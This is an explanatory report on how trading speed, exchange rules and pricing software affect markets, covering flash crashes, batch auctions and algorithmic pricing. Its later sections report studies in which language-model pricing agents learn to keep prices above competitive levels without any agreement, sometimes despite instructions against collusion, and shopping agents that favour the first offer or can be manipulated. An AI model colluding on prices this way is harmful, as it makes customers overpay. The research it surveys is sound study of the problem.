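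Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, welcomed the study as proof that the spread of fast technology removes the speed differences that raise costs. In his summary, market quality got worse when only a few firms had microwave links and recovered once the links became widely available. But if it only recovered, investors ended up roughly where they had been before any firm had the links.

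### Auctions instead of races

Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the races on the exchanges' rule of ranking orders by arrival time. The rule dates from when people shouted orders across a trading floor and a difference of a few microseconds meant nothing, but computers apply it even to differences that small. The three propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and then matches them all at a single price.

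In the earlier example, the market maker would have until the next auction to withdraw its offer at $100.01. Even if it didn't, the other firms would have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids would raise the price to about $100.05.

If the exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, a sniper 10 microseconds faster than the market maker would benefit only from news that came in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or one ten-thousandth of the time. If price jumps came at random moments, a share that now has 537 races a day would have about one every 19 trading days. A rule change could therefore remove nearly all the races without slowing any trader.

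Taiwan's stock exchange had used batch auctions for years when it began shortening the interval between them, going from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter intervals improved market quality overall. On 23 March 2020, the exchange dropped the auctions and began handling orders one at a time.

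Indriawan and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies on the exchange. They divided the cost of trading into the part that covers market makers' losses to traders who act on news first and the rest, which includes profit. The first part rose from 4.7 to 8.4 hundredths of a per cent of the share price. The rest fell from 17.7 to 15.1, possibly because market makers no longer had to wait five seconds to sell shares they didn't want to hold. For companies whose shares traded less often, the two changes cancelled out.

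Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) examined the same switch and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

| After the switch to continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trading | 5.1% higher | Lower |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best prices | More than twice as many |
| Volatility | Higher | 18% lower |
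| Trading volume | Higher | 15% higher |

Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a commercial interest in continuous markets. The exchange also made the switch just as the pandemic was causing panic in markets worldwide, which makes any simple comparison unreliable. Indriawan and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing each Taiwanese company with a similar one in South Korea and leaving out February, March and April 2020. Their main results held when they put those months back, which makes the findings more convincing, but the data still come from one exchange and one very unusual year.

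Together, the two Taiwanese studies suggest that investors gained when the exchange held auctions more often and lost, on average, when it returned to first-come, first-served trading. Either change could make trading faster, but only the second made traders race to be first.

Evidence from Europe is less favourable to auctions. Zhang and Ibikunle, in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, studied European regulators' restrictions on "dark" trading, which takes place away from public quotes. After the restrictions, more trading moved to auctions lasting less than a second, and it became harder to trade cheaply. But these auctions operated alongside continuous markets, so some of the harm may have come from traders moving between venues. In a theoretical model by Ge and Yang (2025), *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction*, batch auctions make it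 easier to trade but make prices more volatile, and fast trading is beneficial overall.

### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have kept continuous trading but added a short delay, or speed bump. Delaying everything equally would make no difference, because every firm would finish the race later by the same amount, so the exchange has to exempt something from the delay.

In 2017, the stock exchange NYSE American followed its rival IEX in adding a speed bump, which delayed all incoming orders by 350 microseconds (Markets Media, *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump*). Some investors had asked the exchange to keep their orders priced in line with the wider market, and the delay let it update those prices before a sniper could trade at the old ones. In a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, Zhu (2022) found that IEX's speed bump improved the market overall but that NYSE American's made little difference.

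The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha chose a different exemption in 2015. It delayed orders that would trade immediately, which gave fast market makers time to see activity on other exchanges and cancel their quotes. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that market makers on Alpha earned more but that investors across the whole Canadian market paid more to trade. An investor trying to buy on several exchanges at once might find the offers on Alpha gone. Other researchers studying the same change did not find this harm.

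### Why exchanges keep the races

Exchanges earn more when people trade more, and sniping produces a lot of trades. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why continuous trading remains dominant, even though batch auctions might save investors money and so attract customers to the exchanges that adopted them. When they wrote in 2021, Cboe was the only American exchange operator with permission to introduce batch auctions, and it planned to hold them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

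Exchanges are still trying to get faster. In October 2026, Bulusu reported in *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* that the Chicago exchange had achieved faster round trips when it tested its trading system in the cloud, which would suit high-frequency traders.

Another option is to sell the right to trade first. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies a blockchain trading platform that replaced speed races with auctions for priority. Without an auction, a firm that expected to make $4 from being first might spend up to $4 on faster equipment or on sending the same order many times. In the auction, it could bid up to $4 instead. Firms would have just as many opportunities to compete for, and market makers could still lose money on old quotes. But the platform would receive the winning bid and could return it to its users, whereas money spent on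 racing can't be recovered.

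## Did machine-speed trading make markets crash more often?

A crash can cost investors far more than the small amounts most of them lose to races between high-frequency traders. On 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most of the fall took less than five minutes, and prices recovered most of it in the next 15.

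One crash can't show whether crashes have become more frequent. But regulators had a record of every trade in the futures market where this one began, so researchers can trace almost second by second what the fast traders did.

### The Flash Crash

Markets were already nervous that day because of Europe's debt crisis. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed what followed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute,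 whatever the price.

Setting the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. For example, if 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the program tries to sell 2,700, even though investors want no more of them than before.

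Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The futures lost about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The official report compares this to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

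At that moment, the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The trouble lasted longer for individual shares. Falling prices had set off many investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level, and few buyers were left to meet them. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that some high-frequency firms' programs had pulled out of the market altogether. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. By 3.08, the futures had almost returned to their level before the drop.

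### Who was to blame?

The official report treats the mutual fund's sale as the trigger, on a day when buyers were already scarce. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" and listed the European news, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets alongside the sale.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis on the day of the crash or in the three days before. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded the most while rarely holding many contracts for long. Over the four days, this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were selling about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors were buying,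 so these middlemen could absorb only a small part of the difference.

The fast traders also behaved much as they had on previous days. The way their buying and selling related to price movements did not detectably change as prices fell, which is evidence against the idea that they caused the crash by suddenly panicking. Their usual trading could still have done harm in that day's unusual conditions. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped sharply as they did so.

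The market data company Nanex disputes the official account, blaming the crash on delays in price data and a flood of quotes. It says the fund's program did most of its selling after prices had reached the bottom. The official figures partly support Nanex. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and prices recovered while it sold the other 40,000. The size of the sale therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and the number of willing buyers at each moment must also have mattered a great deal.

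### Thousands of smaller crashes

People could watch the Flash Crash as it happened, but many smaller crashes are too fast for that. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for sudden moves in the price of a single share. They counted a crash when the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upward. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

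Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds as between 900 and 1,000. Among events longer than a second, sizes fitted a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The sizes no longer fitted this pattern when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950.

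Johnson and his co-authors think this is the point at which people can no longer react in time. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and react. On shorter timescales, programs trade only with each other.

To explain why this would lead to more crashes, the researchers built a model in which *N* traders compete by looking for patterns in recent prices. If each trader considers only the last *m* price movements, and each movement is either up or down, the market has about 2^(*m* + 1) distinct strategies. What matters is the ratio

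η = 2^(*m* + 1) ÷ *N*

Traders crowd into the same strategies when η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is below 1, while few do the same thing at once when it is above 1. Very fast programs have to be simple, with little memory of past prices (a small *m*), so crowding is likely.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 traders buys or sells one share. If they decide independently, most of the purchases and sales cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 100 shares. But if *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies. If the traders split evenly among these and everyone with the same strategy acts together, each group moves 625 shares at once and the typical imbalance is about 2,500. The price then jumps much further with the same number of traders. Johnson calls these groups "cyber mobs" in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a university press release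 about the published version of the study.

The model shows how such crashes could happen without bad news or a faulty program. The researchers couldn't show that real crashes happened this way because they had no data on who made each trade, and they noted that other explanations might fit.

### Many programs or one order?

One rival explanation is that a single large order can cause an ultrafast crash. American shares trade on several exchanges at once, and the rules protect only the best price on each. Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of $10.00, $9.95 and $9.90, while exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 500 at $9.99. Someone who wants to sell 400 shares immediately has to respect B's $10.00 bid but can ignore its $9.99 bids. An "intermarket sweep order" lets the seller send 100 shares to B and the other 300 to A, where the price falls by 1 per cent. There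 were buyers for all 400 shares at $9.99 or better, but finding them would have taken longer.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 crashes and spikes from four turbulent months, using almost the same definition as Johnson's group. They attributed 68 per cent to sweep orders and 5 per cent to exchanges automatically passing orders on to each other, and could not classify the remaining 28 per cent. In one of the crashes, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6 per cent in less than 0.4 seconds and immediately recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades in that crash were marked as sweep orders.

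Johnson's group had argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and spikes were about equally common, while a faulty rule about falling prices should produce mainly crashes. That argument doesn't apply here, since a sweep order can push a price up as easily as down, depending on whether it is to buy or sell.

Sweep orders made up about 87 per cent of the trades in these events, compared with 32 per cent of trading volume on the day of the Flash Crash, so they probably played a part. But the mark on a trade shows only the kind of order, not who sent it or why, so some of these orders could still have come from programs reacting to each other.

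Speed matters in both explanations, but in different ways. Adding more varied traders should make crashes smaller if Johnson's group is right. If Golub and his co-authors are right, it would be better to change the rules so that orders have to use the good prices available on other exchanges.

### Did ultrafast crashes become more common?

Markets crashed long before computers traded on them, but people on a trading floor could hardly make ten trades in the same share within 1.5 seconds, so machines made this kind of crash possible. We can't tell from this whether such crashes kept becoming more common as the machines got faster, or whether markets now have more crashes of all kinds.

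The number of events seems to depend heavily on how troubled the market is. Golub's team counted 2,919 events in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, but only 491 in May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash. Trading did not slow by a similar factor between those months, so speed alone does not explain the drop. The four months Golub's team studied contained more than a quarter of all the events recorded over about five years. Banks, which were at the centre of the crisis, also had a disproportionate share of the events. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 717 events in the shares of a single bank, Morgan Stanley, in 2007 and 2008.

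*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended that study to 2014 and 2021. The table includes only events that lasted up to two seconds, because the earlier study used that limit.

| Period | Shares studied | Events | Events per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | Up to 500 | 5,529 | At least 5.5 |
| 2014 | 100 | 585 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

The rate in 2014 was close to the rate in 2007–08, although the fastest traders had become many times faster. The rate in 2021 was much higher, but it includes 444 events in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when small investors were buying heavily to force up the prices of shares that professionals had bet against. Without those events, the rate for 2021 falls to about 11.

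These figures are evidence against crashes increasing in proportion to trading speed, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The samples contain different companies, and 2014 was much calmer than 2008, so the crash rate could have stayed steady even if the same amount of turmoil caused more crashes in 2014.

Henrichs and his co-authors blame brief shortages of buyers or sellers. Spreads tended to widen before an event began, and the largest jumps usually came after relatively little trading. Many events occurred just after the market opened at 9.30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when there are often few orders. The researchers conclude that it doesn't matter whether people or programs are trading, since either can cancel an order and leave a gap. But their data don't identify traders, so they can't test whether fast programs leave such gaps more often.

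Other markets have also had sudden crashes. The British pound had one on 7 October 2016. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described it as part of a series that had reached markets whose size once helped protect them. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) quote this assessment in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* and cite evidence of frequent crashes in futures on gold, oil, corn and government bonds.

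### Do fast traders stop a fall or join it?

Studies that identify the traders come closer to showing what fast trading does in a crash. The main question is whether fast traders supply liquidity, by offering to buy when others are desperate to sell, or use it up by selling too.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that fast traders usually supply liquidity during extreme price moves. The researchers counted the largest 0.1 per cent of each share's ten-second price changes as extreme. Fast traders absorbed the pressure from slower traders when one share moved on its own, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several moved at once. The researchers found little evidence that fast traders caused the moves. An early draft used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of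 High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*.

This method can't show whether extreme moves have become more common, because it always selects one interval in a thousand. A trading day of six and a half hours has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so each share averages about two "extreme" moves a day, whether the market is calm or volatile.

In Paris, Bellia's group reached a much less favourable conclusion, using 2013 data on 37 large French companies in which the French regulator had labelled each trader as fast or slow. They found 148 flash crashes, an average of four per company. Fast traders at investment banks started most of them, and fast market makers made them worse, especially when several shares fell together. The exchange paid some of these market makers rebates for supplying liquidity. Slower traders bought at the lower prices.

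The two studies covered different kinds of crash. In one of the Paris examples, shares in the engineering company Technip lost 2.35 per cent over 15 minutes. No ten-second price change during that fall was large enough to stand out, so Brogaard's method would have missed it. The studies also define fast traders differently. Nasdaq's labels usually cover only specialist firms, while in Paris the fast desks of investment banks made 61 per cent of all trades.

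The evidence conflicts even for very short events. *HFTs and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) studied 74 Nasdaq companies from 2008 to 2010 and found that fast traders worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds but not those lasting ten. The paper called the overall evidence on mini flash crashes ambiguous.

Brogaard and Bellia do agree that fast traders are less helpful when many shares fall together. One likely reason is that each firm can buy only a limited amount of stock. A firm willing to risk $10 million on unwanted shares can do a lot to steady one company's price, but if 50 companies fall at once, it has only $200,000 for each. Fast traders may therefore prevent many small crashes but fail to stop a few large ones, or even deepen them. If so, the number of crashes could fall while the worst ones did more damage.

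In an essay on Canadian and American markets from *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, Sokolov (2017) found that firms that supply liquidity usually have more reason to stay in the market during an extreme price move than to leave. If they expect the price to bounce back, they can profit by buying near the bottom.

Evidence about everyday volatility is mixed too. *HFTs and Flash Events* cites two 2013 studies that found fast traders reduced it over short periods. But prices became less volatile when rain cut off the fastest firms' microwave links, although the market was still fully automated. Automation may reduce volatility on most days, while a large gap in speed between traders may increase it.

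### Circuit breakers

Exchanges try to limit crashes with circuit breakers, which pause or slow trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker caused the five-second pause in the Flash Crash. The Chicago exchange's computers stop trading if a chain of stop-loss orders would push the E-mini's price beyond a set range, which in 2010 was six index points (roughly half a per cent) in either direction. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then sets a single new price.

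Other exchanges use different methods. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange could switch a share from automatic trading to a manual auction after a large move, usually between 1 and 5 per cent, to give a dealer time to find more buyers. The Paris exchange sets a "collar", a range of allowed prices around a reference price. If an order would trade outside that range, the exchange either fills only the part that fits within it or stops trading and holds an auction.

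A pause in trading interrupts the feedback between falling prices and automatic selling, and lets potential buyers place orders while the price stays still. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but programs have plenty of time to respond. In the Flash Crash, the futures stopped falling as soon as trading resumed after a five-second pause, which suggests the pause helped, though prices might have turned around anyway.

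Sandberg objects that circuit breakers stop only "pre-described events" and so could create a false sense of security. A good trigger has to go off in every dangerous situation and no harmless ones, which a simple measure of price or volume is unlikely to do.

The Flash Crash supports this objection. The futures fell by about 3 per cent, many times the six-point limit, before the pause, because the limit applied to sudden jumps and the price had gone down in smaller steps. The pause also covered only the futures, and hundreds of shares and funds kept trading at absurd prices after the futures had begun to recover.

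None of the 148 crashes in Paris set off the exchange's safeguards. Tighter limits would have caught some of them, but would also have caused false alarms. On the day Technip's shares crashed, their largest ten-second fall was 0.25 per cent. It came about an hour before the crash, during a volatile period that left the price almost unchanged. A limit on ten-second moves strict enough to stop the crash would have halted trading unnecessarily earlier that morning.

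A circuit breaker can still be useful even if it doesn't stop every crash. It can work against a mistaken order, a faulty program or a panic because it doesn't need to identify the cause of a fall. Some failures cost too much to leave to the market. When the exchange operator BATS first sold its own shares to the public on 23 March 2012, their price dropped from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds. The company withdrew the shares from trading that day.

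### If AI traders think alike

The trading data in these studies end in 2021, so they provide little evidence about traders that use today's AI models. But the model of crowded strategies suggests that the number of different strategies traders use is what matters, and AI could raise or lower that number.

Older trading programs sometimes reacted to words regardless of context. Sandberg notes that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once the price was moving, even a trader who knew the truth had reason to trade in the same direction. A modern language model would probably recognise that the tweet marked an anniversary, so such models could prevent some false alarms. Traders that can weigh more information could also follow more varied strategies.

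But many firms might rely on the same few AI models. Suppose 1,000 funds each decide whether to buy or sell $1 million of shares. If they decide independently, the typical gap between total buying and selling is about $32 million. If each fund instead follows one of five models, and all funds using the same model make the same choice, the typical gap is about $447 million, or 14 times as much. This is an extreme case, because funds with different goals, data and instructions would often get different advice from the same model.

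The danger also depends on how fast the models are. A language model that needs several seconds to read the news and reply can't take part in a crash that lasts less than half a second. It could add to slower falls like those in Paris, where people or other programs would have time to respond. But firms might also use the same model to write their fastest trading programs. Those programs could share a strategy, or a mistake, even if no AI model is involved when they trade.

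Crowding creates an opportunity for anyone who does the opposite. In the Johnson group's model, adding traders whose strategies oppose the most popular ones can make crashes about ten times smaller. A fund that buys when others are selling for no good reason can profit from the recovery, as slower traders did in Paris. It needs enough money to survive until prices recover, and its traders must be willing, or its software programmed, to trade against the majority.

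Regulators could look for crowding before it causes a crash, for example by asking firms which models they use and testing how those models react to the same bad news. Ordinary circuit breakers would be little help because, as Sandberg points out, they track measures such as price and volume and may miss a change in how closely different investments move together.

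## How do pricing programs and AI shopping agents change competition?

Shops, like traders, use programs that watch their rivals and react quickly, but this speed can make shops compete less. A price cut wins customers only until rivals respond, so a shop that expects an instant response has little reason to cut prices. Customers then pay more, even if the shops have made no agreement.

### When one shop reacts faster

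Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model two firms that sell similar products but change their prices at different speeds. Suppose two shops sell goods that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 100 units a week when their prices are equal, and the more expensive shop loses 10 sales to its rival for every dollar of difference. If both set their prices at the same moment once a week, each charges $10 and earns $1,000. Neither can earn more by changing its price alone, since charging $9 or $11 would earn it $990.

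Now suppose one shop can change its price at any time. It will always charge its most profitable price, which is $5 plus half the slow shop's price. Knowing this, the slow shop does best by charging $15, and the fast shop then charges $12.50.

If the fast shop had to stay at $12.50, the slow shop could cut its price from $15 to $11.25 and raise its profit from $1,125 to about $1,266. But the fast shop would immediately drop its price to about $10.63, and the slow shop would earn only $1,055, so it is better off staying at $15.

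The table shows Brown and MacKay's example in dollars and adds a cartel, in which the shops agree on the price that maximises their total profit.

| When the fast shop can respond | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not until next week | $10 | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Halfway through the week | $12 | $11 | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| Immediately | $15 | $12.50 | $1,125 | $1,563 |
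| Cartel | $15 | $15 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

When the fast shop responds immediately, customers pay $13.44 on average instead of $10, and the fast shop earns more than it would in a cartel. Its speed keeps both shops' prices high, even though it looks like the more aggressive competitor because it charges less and responds to every price cut.

In this model, the price depends on the difference in speed between the two shops. If the slow shop buys the same software and both can change prices at the same moments, the price returns to $10. A shop with a slow rival would therefore give up as much as 21 per cent of its profit to be able to respond halfway through the week. If both were that fast, one would give up as much as 8 per cent of its profit to become slow again. High-frequency traders have no such reason to be slow, because the loser of a trading race gets nothing.

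Equal speed may not protect customers if both shops use programs that follow fixed rules. Suppose each program charges $10 plus a third of the other shop's price. Both prices settle at $15, the cartel price. If one shop cut its price to $12, the other's would fall to $14, and the first shop would earn $1,440 instead of $1,500. Neither rule contains a threat or depends on past behaviour, so a regulator reading the code might see nothing suspicious. Other simple rules could support almost any price, high or low, which weakens this result. But when Brown and MacKay simulated firms that experimented with such rules, most ended up above the competitive price.

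### How often online shops change their prices

To see whether real shops differ in how fast they change prices, Brown and MacKay recorded the prices of allergy drugs every hour from April 2018 to October 2019 at five large American online retailers: Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They don't identify which results belong to which retailer.

| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price compared with retailer A |
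|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | 37% | – |
| B | Within an hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Daily | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 2.4% | 33% higher |

The fastest retailers had the lowest prices for identical products, as the model predicts. They also seemed to be watching the slower retailers' prices. In the three days after retailer D changed the price of a product, A changed its price for that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and B 34 per cent more often.

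Slow retailers might charge more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers. Brown and MacKay checked shipping and distribution costs and found that these explained little of the gap. They then fitted a version of their model to the data and estimated that average prices were 5 per cent higher than if all five retailers had set prices at the same time. Unlike the price gaps, which were observed directly, this estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

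Small sellers can also buy fast pricing software. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a company that charges $249 a month for software that reacts to competitors "in 90 seconds" and $79 for a version that reprices hourly. Two sellers using the same company's software can therefore reprice at different speeds.

*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test from a petrol market where several firms shared detailed, frequent data on each other's prices. After an antitrust case, one firm lost access to the data under a remedy meant to make collusion harder. The resulting imbalance in information weakened competition and raised prices and profit margins, because the firm could no longer react quickly to its rivals and was in effect committed to not responding to them.

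### Coercion by a faster rival

A fast firm can do even better if it also sticks to one rule for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives an example in which the competitive price is 1 and the cartel price is 2. The fast firm's program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the program instantly switches to the most profitable price in response, which usually means undercutting the rival.

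| | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coercion | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

The rival goes along with this because it can't earn more by refusing. It ends up charging more than a cartel would, so customers move to the fast firm, which gets almost all of the extra profit. Unlike a cartel member, the rival doesn't need to care about the future. It doesn't even need to know that the program exists. A rival that experiments with its own price will find that cuts bring in few customers, because the program responds to each cut, and it may conclude that its customers don't care much about price.

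This extreme case assumes an instant response and a permanent commitment. But if the commitment is permanent, the fast firm earns more than its share of a cartel's profit even if its response takes about half the time between the rival's price changes. The model has not been fitted to real prices, so it shows how much harm a speed gap could do, but not how often this happens.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

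In these models, somebody chooses the pricing rule, but other programs find their own by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, such as each combination of last week's prices. It updates the score based on the profits that follow, usually picks the price with the highest score, and occasionally tries another at random.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

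The two shops in the first example show why this can work. If both charge $15, a shop that drops to $12.50 earns an extra $62.50 that week. If the other shop then starts a price war and both charge $10 for a week, the first shop loses $500. A program can learn from this without understanding retaliation, because the scores for low prices will fall.

German petrol stations provided early evidence from a real market. In the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues used sudden changes in stations' behaviour to infer when they had adopted pricing software. Adoption raised margins by 9 per cent on average, but only where a station had competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

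Collusion between programs would explain this pattern better than a speed gap would, because a speed gap should raise prices even when only one station adopts a program. But Brown and MacKay point out that fixed rules at both stations could produce the same pattern without collusion. The petrol study of a data loss does support a speed gap, so both mechanisms may operate in different markets.

Q-learning programs are slow to train, and competitors can exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models avoid much of this problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of models to maximise long-term profit and had them set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, but prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

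Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The researchers also paused some runs and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least partly a cause of the high prices. A later revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

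### Mixed markets

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same program, but real sellers have different software, goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
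|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when there were four or five sellers, and most differences between sellers also weakened it. Using models of different sizes did not weaken it, although prices took longer to settle.

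A later experiment suggests that four sellers may not be enough to protect customers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers used small, cheap models from four companies for 200 rounds. When all four used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Four GPT sellers captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers.

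Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices. There was more collusion in markets with Gemini than the other models' behaviour alone would suggest, and less in markets with Claude. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as variety, so encouraging firms to use different suppliers may not be enough to protect competition. Sharing one supplier may still carry its own risk. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model can end up colluding.

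The strongest challenge to the early results concerns the older learning programs. Lee cites several researchers who argue that Q-learning programs sometimes only appear to collude, because they stop trying new prices before finding that a lower one would earn more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After 10 million rounds, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 possible pairings.

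Pairs of pricing programs that learned only from their own profits needed a median of 600,000 rounds to finish learning to compete. That would take 68 years at one price an hour but about 14 months at one a minute, so faster repricing would help customers in this case.

Language models priced differently depending on their set-up. They kept prices high when they were given the individual prices from recent rounds, including the rival's, and chose a new price each round. They moved towards the competitive price when they were given a summary of their own profits and revised their strategy only every 25 rounds or so. The two set-ups differed in too many ways to show whether the slower schedule was responsible. But the results show that auditing the model and its instructions isn't enough, since the same model can raise prices in one system and compete in another.

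It's also unclear whether sellers can prevent collusion by telling their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied sellers that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, a ban written into the instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

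Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so enforcement is difficult when there isn't one. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* suggests two alternatives. Regulators could stop programs from using rivals' prices but let them respond to costs and demand, or limit how often firms may change prices. With a weekly limit, the two shops in the first example would both go back to charging $10. But shops also couldn't respond to a sudden shortage, and might charge more on average to cover that risk.

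### When agents do the shopping

Customers can also use agents. A shopping agent can compare hundreds of sellers, read the small print and place the order, which most people don't have time to do for a small purchase. If sellers expect agents to find the best offer, they have more reason to improve their own.

This depends on the agents choosing well. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In tasks such as choosing a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, customers' agents tended to favour the first proposal they received. The order in which the market showed businesses therefore affected who got the sale, and small changes to the market's rules noticeably changed the results. Some agents could also be manipulated.

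A bias like this rewards sellers for speed that doesn't help customers. Suppose one restaurant sells a meal for $20 and another sells the same meal for $16, and an agent accepts whichever offer comes first 80 per cent of the time. If the expensive restaurant always answers first, it will sell 80 of every 100 meals, and its customers will overpay by $320 in total. The cheaper restaurant would gain more by buying a faster computer than by cutting its price further, which would lead to another race like the one between high-frequency traders.

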